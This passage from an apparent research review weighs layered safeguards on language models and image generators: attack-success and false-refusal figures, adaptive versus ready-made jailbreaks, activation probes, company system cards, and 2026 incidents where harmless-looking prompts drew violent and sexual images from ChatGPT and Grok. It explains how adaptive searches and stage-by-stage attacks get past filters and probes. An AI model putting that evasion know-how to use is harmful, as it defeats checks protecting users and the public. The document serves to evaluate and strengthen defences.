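Luo and Han also tested the three set-ups on two small models from a newer generation, with 200 harmful goals from another benchmark. They measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Without protection, neither model produced any false refusals under this measure.

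| Model | Priority | Average reduction | Worst case | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Security | 100.0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Answer quality | 92.3% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Memory | 90.4% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Security | 96.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Answer quality | 96.1% | 13.0% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Memory | 84.8% | 57.0% | 1.2% |

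The combinations clearly remained useful, but the averages can mislead. On GPT-5.4-mini, the answer-quality and memory set-ups reduced attack success by similar amounts on average, 92.3% and 90.4%. But no attack succeeded on more than 1% of goals with the answer-quality set-up, while one still succeeded on more than a fifth with the memory set-up. The averages are close because they give every attack equal weight, including those that rarely worked to begin with. One attack succeeded on only 2% of goals without safeguards and 0.5% with the answer-quality set-up, and this reduction of just 75% lowers that set-up's average.

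Luo and Han don't report results for the strongest commercial models. In early tests, those models' own safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks, which left little for an added filter to improve.

### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference is in the attacks. Luo and Han chose five attacks because they succeeded against unprotected models, and most were ready-made prompts or templates. They acknowledge that this choice may have missed attacks that target particular defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a search that adapted its prompts to the safeguard it was attacking.

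Alotaibi and Ahmed provide direct evidence that this matters, because they also tried a ready-made attack on the same model and safeguards. It succeeded 32% of the time against unprotected Vicuna-7B. The safety instruction reduced this to 13%, the perturbation vote to 5%, and the likelihood filter to zero. All three safeguards had done little or nothing against the adaptive search. Luo and Han saw a similar contrast with another likelihood filter, which reduced one ready-made attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 93% to 1% but left another's at 94%.

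The safeguards also differed in strength. Most of Luo and Han's filters were trained guard models that each stopped many attacks alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one such model but left it out of their pairs. Testing two nearly inactive safeguards together can't show much about whether two effective ones would complement each other.

Thresholds may explain some of the rest. Several of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards used thresholds chosen on general instructions, which were too lenient on attacks and too strict on some harmless prompts. A trained guard model usually comes with a decision rule its developers have already tuned.

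The age of the target models probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since both studies used Vicuna-7B. But both sets of results are a poor guide to current systems, because Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 date from 2023 and are tiny by today's standards.

Luo and Han's percentages are therefore best read as measuring protection against people who reuse known attacks, which is valuable because many attackers do. A determined attacker could succeed much more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which researchers defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

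A similar pattern appears in safeguards that developers build into a model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore it, but they could use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, the retraining method that Zou and colleagues introduced, largely prevented the models from using supplied information but was much easier to undo by further training. Combining data filtering with circuit breaking protected against more kinds of attack than either alone. None of the safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

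### Why probes helped Anthropic's system but not this stack

Anthropic's text system, Constitutional Classifiers++, caught clearly more attacks when it combined a probe with a text classifier, but the probes around Vicuna-7B contributed nothing. Both designs use a weighted sum of activations but have little else in common.

| | Anthropic's probe | The probes around Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| When it reads activations | Throughout the reply | Before the reply |
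| Layers it reads | All | One each |
| How the system uses its score | Averages it with a classifier's score | Lets each probe veto a prompt |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 100 varied harmful goals |
| Attacks in the main test of the probe | Stored attempts by people | Automated search against the probe |

Experiments support only some of these differences as explanations. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe let more attacks through when it read fewer layers. Averaging scores can use weak signals that a veto ignores. But on Vicuna-7B the optimised prompts scored far below the middle-layer probe's threshold, so averaging alone would probably not have caught them.

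Reading the reply seems the most likely reason for the difference. Using text classifiers rather than probes, Cunningham and colleagues observed that requests split into harmless-looking pieces often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the model put the pieces back together. Chua and colleagues provide more relevant evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, where rewording suppressed the internal harm signal in the prompt but not in the reply. Still, this explanation is a conjecture, because nobody has moved the Vicuna probes to the reply and repeated the search. That experiment would take fairly few resources.

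The attackers may matter just as much. Anthropic used stored attempts from people who had not practised against its probe, whereas the automated search could test hundreds of candidates per goal against the Vicuna probes. Anthropic's later human red-teaming included the probe but tested only the complete system, so it doesn't show how well the probe alone would withstand an automated search. An attacker who could see the probe's scores would have a much easier task.

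### The missing image experiment

No published image study appears to have compared prompt and output filters, an in-process safeguard, and the two combined under an adaptive attack. The papers on In-Generation Detection and similar detectors tested them without the other filters, and researchers have mostly tested steering without those filters too.

*InGuard*, a paper from a group at Alibaba, probably comes closest to testing the layers together. In its system, a classifier reads the prompt's embeddings and blocks the most dangerous requests. The system edits the embeddings of less dangerous requests to steer generation, and a detector checks the estimated image partway through. The group compared this system with an "outer guardrail" that combines a prompt classifier with a classifier for finished images.

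*InGuard* and the outer guardrail were both tested on prompts that a vision-language model had written from real pictures, covering sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters. Across five generators, *InGuard* reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, which matched or exceeded the outer guardrail's. It also disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than the guardrail did and added about a quarter as many parameters.

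This is encouraging evidence that safeguards inside the pipeline can replace outer filters, but it doesn't show how much the safeguards add when the filters are also in place. The prompts came from ordinary pictures, not from an attacker trying to get past either system. Many wouldn't have produced a harmful image even without safeguards. The sexual prompts yielded sexual images 31% to 77% of the time, depending on the generator.

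Other image studies have combined two interventions without adding an ordinary filter. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a steering method with one probe based on text and another based on example images. Removing the text probe lowered the method's success rate on harassment from 63% to 40%, and removing the image probe lowered its success rate on self-harm from 58% to 35%. The two probes evidently help with different kinds of harm, although these figures come from only 60 prompts per category. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining a retrained text encoder with a retrained denoiser. The encoder mainly resisted attacks, while the denoiser was better at removing many concepts at once.

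### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test would attack the same image generator under five conditions:

1. No safeguards.
2. A prompt filter and an output filter.
3. An in-process detector alone.
4. The prompt filter, the output filter and the in-process detector.
5. The prompt filter, the output filter and another ordinary filter.

The fifth condition matters because any extra layer might help. If a second output filter helped as much as the in-process detector, reading the generator's internal state would not offer any special protection, though it could still save computation. The output filter should be a current vision-language model with a written policy, not Stable Diffusion's 2022 checker.

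Researchers should adjust thresholds so that every protected condition refuses the same share of harmless requests. The harmless requests should include both ordinary traffic and difficult cases such as medical illustrations. Confirming a low refusal rate takes many requests. Even if a system refused none of 3,000, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 0.1%.

Attackers should start over against each condition with the same number of attempts, and should see only what a real user would see. The experiment should use at least two automated attack methods, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's results changed so much with the second. Skilled people should attack the system too. Repeated attacks on the unprotected generator would show how much the results vary by chance.

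People who don't know which safeguards were active should judge whether each finished picture is harmful. Researchers should also record what every layer would have decided about each attempt, even if another layer had already blocked it. For attempts that the in-process detector stopped, this means finishing the image privately so that the output filter can judge it. Researchers could then count the harmful attempts that both kinds of safeguard miss.

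The number of different harmful goals matters more than the number of attempts, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose attackers achieve 10% of goals against the prompt and output filters alone and 5% after the researchers add the in-process detector. A simple comparison would need about 430 goals in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 2% and 1%, it would need about 2,300 in each condition. Using the same goals in every condition would reduce these numbers somewhat.

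## What deployed image systems and public failures show

Companies that run image generators are best placed to run such an experiment, because they have the filters, the attack prompts and the traffic. Their published safety reports, usually called system cards or model cards, contain parts of it. Most of the figures concern prompt and output filters, but they help show how much another layer could add.

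### Where the companies' safeguards act

OpenAI publishes the most detail. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an image generator that received its prompts from ChatGPT. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers a later image generator built into the chat model, and the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers a video generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* cover two more recent image generators. In the table, a dash means that the card describes no safeguard at that stage.

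| System | Before generation | During generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Chat-model refusals, prompt classifiers, word lists, rewriting of prompts | Steering by a classifier, only on a second attempt | Image classifiers |
| 4o image generation | Chat-model refusals, classifiers on the prompt and uploaded images | – | Classifiers for child sexual abuse material, a reasoning model that checks the image |
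| Sora 2 | Classifiers on the prompt and uploaded images | – | Checks on video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Text classifiers, a reasoning model that checks the prompt and uploaded images | – | The same reasoning model checks the image |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Language-model policy checks, a reasoning model that checks the prompt and uploaded images | – | The same reasoning model checks the image |

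Only DALL·E 3 has an entry in the middle column. When OpenAI writes that generation "stops" in Images 2.5 if an image breaks its policy on biological risks, it is referring to checks on uploaded and finished images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a card for a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

The generator's design may be part of the reason. 4o image generation is autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, so it has no denoising steps for a detector like IGD or Wukong to monitor. An activation probe like the one Anthropic runs on text would be a more natural choice, but nobody seems to have published a test of one on this kind of image generator.

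Google publishes much less about its image safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists training measures, such as reinforcement learning and dataset filtering, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) has the same list. Neither card explains where the filters act or gives any results for them, though both have long tables on image quality.

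Because of these omissions, outsiders have no measurement of what an in-process safeguard contributes to these systems. The companies may still run such safeguards, since Google's lists are explicitly incomplete and a company might not want to tell attackers about every layer.

### DALL·E 3's steered second attempt

DALL·E 3 combined an output filter with steering in 2023. A classifier checked every finished image for nudity or sexual content, which OpenAI calls "racy" content. When it flagged an image, the system ran the same prompt again and used the classifier to steer the diffusion process away from images likely to be flagged.

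OpenAI aimed this steering at harmless prompts that occasionally produced suggestive pictures, such as a request for someone having a picnic in a park. On prompts chosen to provoke this problem, the rate of such pictures "dropped to 0.7%" in the launch version. OpenAI gives no earlier rate, and the launch version also had other new safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how much the steering helped.

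The steering started only after the classifier had flagged an image, so it couldn't prevent any image that the classifier missed. Its main benefit was to replace a refusal with a usable picture. That could matter a lot, because the classifier had a false-positive rate of 10.4% on one of OpenAI's test sets.

Using one classifier both to steer an image and to approve it is also risky. Steering pushes the image toward what the classifier scores as acceptable, and some images that score well may still be racy. A separate classifier for the final check would probably be safer.

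This classifier also shows how much an ordinary output filter can improve. OpenAI at first labelled its training images according to their prompts, but found that prompts flagged as unsafe often produced safe images. The labels for IGD, the detector that reads predicted noise, have the same weakness. OpenAI relabelled the images with the help of a tool that analyses the images themselves, and added examples with a small offensive area pasted into a harmless image. It also had the classifier check three overlapping parts of each image. On 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the share caught rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. The false-positive rate on the other test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

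### What refusals by the chat model added

The clearest published test of adding a layer to a deployed image system is OpenAI's test of 4o image generation. OpenAI tested its prompt and output filters together, then added refusals by the chat model that receives the user's request. On conversations written by human red-teamers, the refusals raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests served from 94.1% to 85.6%. The table gives these results as error rates, along with those from two other sets of prompts.

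| Source of the prompts | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | Acceptable requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe results and more than doubled the wrongful refusals, but it had little effect on either in the real-world scenarios. The first two sets probably contain many requests close to the limits of OpenAI's policy, so the 14.4% refusal rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

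The chat model decides whether to call the image generator, so its refusals come before generation begins and do not test an in-process safeguard. The result is still a useful warning that adding a layer can have drawbacks.

It also doesn't show that chat refusals were the best way to get the extra safety. OpenAI could have made its existing filters stricter until they, too, refused 14.4% of acceptable requests. If that had reduced unsafe results to 2.9% or less, the system wouldn't have needed the extra layer.

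### How much the two checks overlap in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI published figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that are missing from nearly all research on image safeguards. It generated images from adversarial prompts and used the consensus of ten AI grader judgements per image to decide which ones broke its policy. For each harmful image, it then recorded whether the prompt check would have caught it and whether the image check would have, regardless of what the other did. This makes it possible to directly count the harmful images that both checks missed.

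OpenAI tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before making the picture. The last four rows of the table are calculations from the published counts.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Harmful images that both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
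| Harmful images that the prompt check missed | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Harmful images that the image check missed | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Joint misses expected if the checks failed independently | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Correlation of misses | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The prompt check and the image check failed almost independently. Both missed 27 images in standard mode and 58 in thinking mode, compared with about 20 and 56 if their failures had been fully independent. Adding the prompt check to the image check reduced missed harmful images by 69% in standard mode and 46% in thinking mode. This is good evidence that prompt and output filters can complement each other in a real product.

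It is also harder for in-process safeguards to improve on than Stable Diffusion's old checker. In standard mode, 27 of the 3,112 images, or 0.87%, were harmful and got past both checks. If an in-process detector missed 10% of those, the share would fall to about 0.09%. If the same images were also hard for the detector and it missed 60%, the share would fall only to about 0.5%. OpenAI could find out which miss rate is closer by running a detector on these prompts.

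The figures probably make the checks look somewhat better than they are. The grader and the image check are both AI models that analyze the picture, so both may have missed some of the same harmful images, which would then not appear among the 685. The prompts were also a fixed set that nobody adapted to get past these particular checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on text suggest that an adaptive attacker could get past them far more often.

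OpenAI also doesn't report a false-refusal rate for Images 2.0 or Images 2.5. In standard mode, 99.1% of the adversarial prompts led to a safe result, but a system that refused every request would score 100%. The false-refusal rate is the most important figure missing from the newer cards because the 4o card recorded a large increase in refusals.

### Thinking mode and the harder cases that remain

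OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture instead of following it, which reduced the share of harmful images from 22.0% to 6.7%. This looks like steering to the user, but it comes from training, not from a separate safeguard acting during generation.

However, the share that reached the user after both checks hardly changed, at 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer harmful images, but the checks missed a much larger share of them. If the checks had caught harmful images at the same rate as in standard mode, only about 0.26% of thinking mode's images would have been harmful and reached the user.

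This is probably because the model's training eliminated the most obvious cases, which the filters would have caught anyway. Littlewood and Strigini's model predicts this when the same requests are hard for every layer. Steering an image system could likewise remove blatant nudity or gore but leave subtler images that the output filter also misses. If so, tests of steering without the filters would greatly overstate what it adds to them.

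Other differences between the modes could have contributed. Thinking mode can look things up and produce more elaborate pictures, which may make some of its harmful images harder to recognise. Its training also lets more users get a picture instead of a refusal, a benefit these figures don't measure.

### Results by type of harm

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports results by category for two models, Sunburst and Flare. The last column of the table below, calculated from the Sunburst figures, is the number of unsafe images shown divided by the sum of unsafe images shown and blocked requests.

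| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe cases that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

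The safeguards stopped nearly all the sexual images but let through about 22% of the unsafe images in the wrongdoing category. The true share could be higher, because some of the blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures. The percentages imply that only one sexual image and seven wrongdoing images got through. Even so, the gap between the two categories is too large to be chance.

It fits what Zhu and colleagues found with images that are harmful because of what they help people do. Tests of in-process image detectors have focused on sexual and violent content, so we can learn little from them about whether such a detector would help where OpenAI's filters are weakest. A forged document might be especially hard to catch midway through generation if its harm depends on small text and other fine details.

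To test Sora 2's checks on finished videos, OpenAI made videos with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The checks missed 4.9% of unsafe videos showing violence and gore, but only 0.3% of those involving self-harm. Self-harm also had the highest rate of wrongly blocked videos, at 5.4%, compared with 3.0% for violence and gore. OpenAI may simply have chosen a stricter setting for self-harm, accepting more wrongly blocked videos in order to miss fewer unsafe ones.

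For some harms, OpenAI relied on rules about who may request what. At launch, Sora 2 blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature for sharing their likeness. This rule addresses consent directly, which no detector can determine from a generator's activations. OpenAI also reviews conversations with Images 2.0 for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts, so an attacker can't always keep trying.

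The percentages in different cards are not comparable. Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 0.87% of adversarial prompts in standard mode in its own card, but the figure is 1.64% in the later card, where it is the baseline. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed. In the later card, the rate was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, but neither difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

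*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without their safeguards. A system might look safe only because its current model can't do much harm, in which case the safeguards might fail on a stronger model. The Images 2.0 card comes close to meeting this standard for the filters, because it reports that 22.0% of images were harmful before filtering. It doesn't meet the standard for safety training, because it includes no results for a version of the model without that training.

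### Failures that outsiders found in 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, found that simple, harmless-looking prompts could make ChatGPT produce graphic images of sexual violence and crime scenes. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, adds that the researchers thought people could use the weakness to make sexual deepfakes of real people. OpenAI replied that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt".

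A month later, Mindgard reported that the same attack worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), a video showed the attack still working the weekend before the article appeared. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused every time. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios.

Both accounts of Grok can be true. If the attack worked on 5% of attempts, someone who tried it ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing only failures. A few refusals are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, and one success gives little information about how often the attack works.

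The ChatGPT case proves that harmful images could get past every layer that was active at the time. It probably involved Images 2.0, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, so it is a useful check on the card's high detection rates. The two are compatible, because a system can catch 96% of harmful images from a fixed set of prompts and still have a weakness that lets someone produce many more.

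Outsiders can't tell which layer was at fault. The prompts looked harmless, so it isn't surprising that a prompt filter missed them. The failure of the check on the finished image is more surprising, because the harm was plainly visible. The checker may have failed to recognise it, or its policy may have allowed more violence in some contexts. An in-process detector that made different mistakes might have helped in the first case, but one that applied the same policy would also have let the images through in the second.

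The attack worked on two companies' products, which suggests that their safeguards share a weakness even though separate teams built them. But the companies may have different policies. SpaceXAI warns users in its terms that Grok may produce sexual or violent content in response to some prompts, so some of what Mindgard found may not have been a failure by that company's standards.

The same problem affects tests of political images. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, repeated its spring disinformation tests on six image generators that October. Only one company showed real safety improvements. Repeated tests give better evidence of a trend than a single incident. However, a generator might produce more fake election images because its filters got worse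 or because its developer chose to allow them. For example, OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures in DALL·E 3, but in 2025 it began to allow many images of adult public figures.

Fake election images are also a poor fit for detectors that read the generator's internal state. A false picture of a closed polling station may contain nothing that an honest illustration wouldn't. The harm depends on what people later claim the picture shows, so watermarks and other records of an image's origin may help more than another detector.

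Companies could use their records to answer some of the questions these incidents leave open. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI published what happened to 500 real prompts that were likely to produce images of public figures. The chat model refused 33.8%, the image system refused another 29.0%, and about 0.7% resulted in a picture of a public figure. After an incident, a company could publish a similar breakdown of how each layer scored the prompts that got through, without revealing the prompts.

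OpenAI could also show whether its fix had worked. Neither The News International nor Axios reports a retest of ChatGPT after the change. Testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be fairly confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time. They would also need to try new wordings, since a fix aimed at one type of prompt may not work against another.
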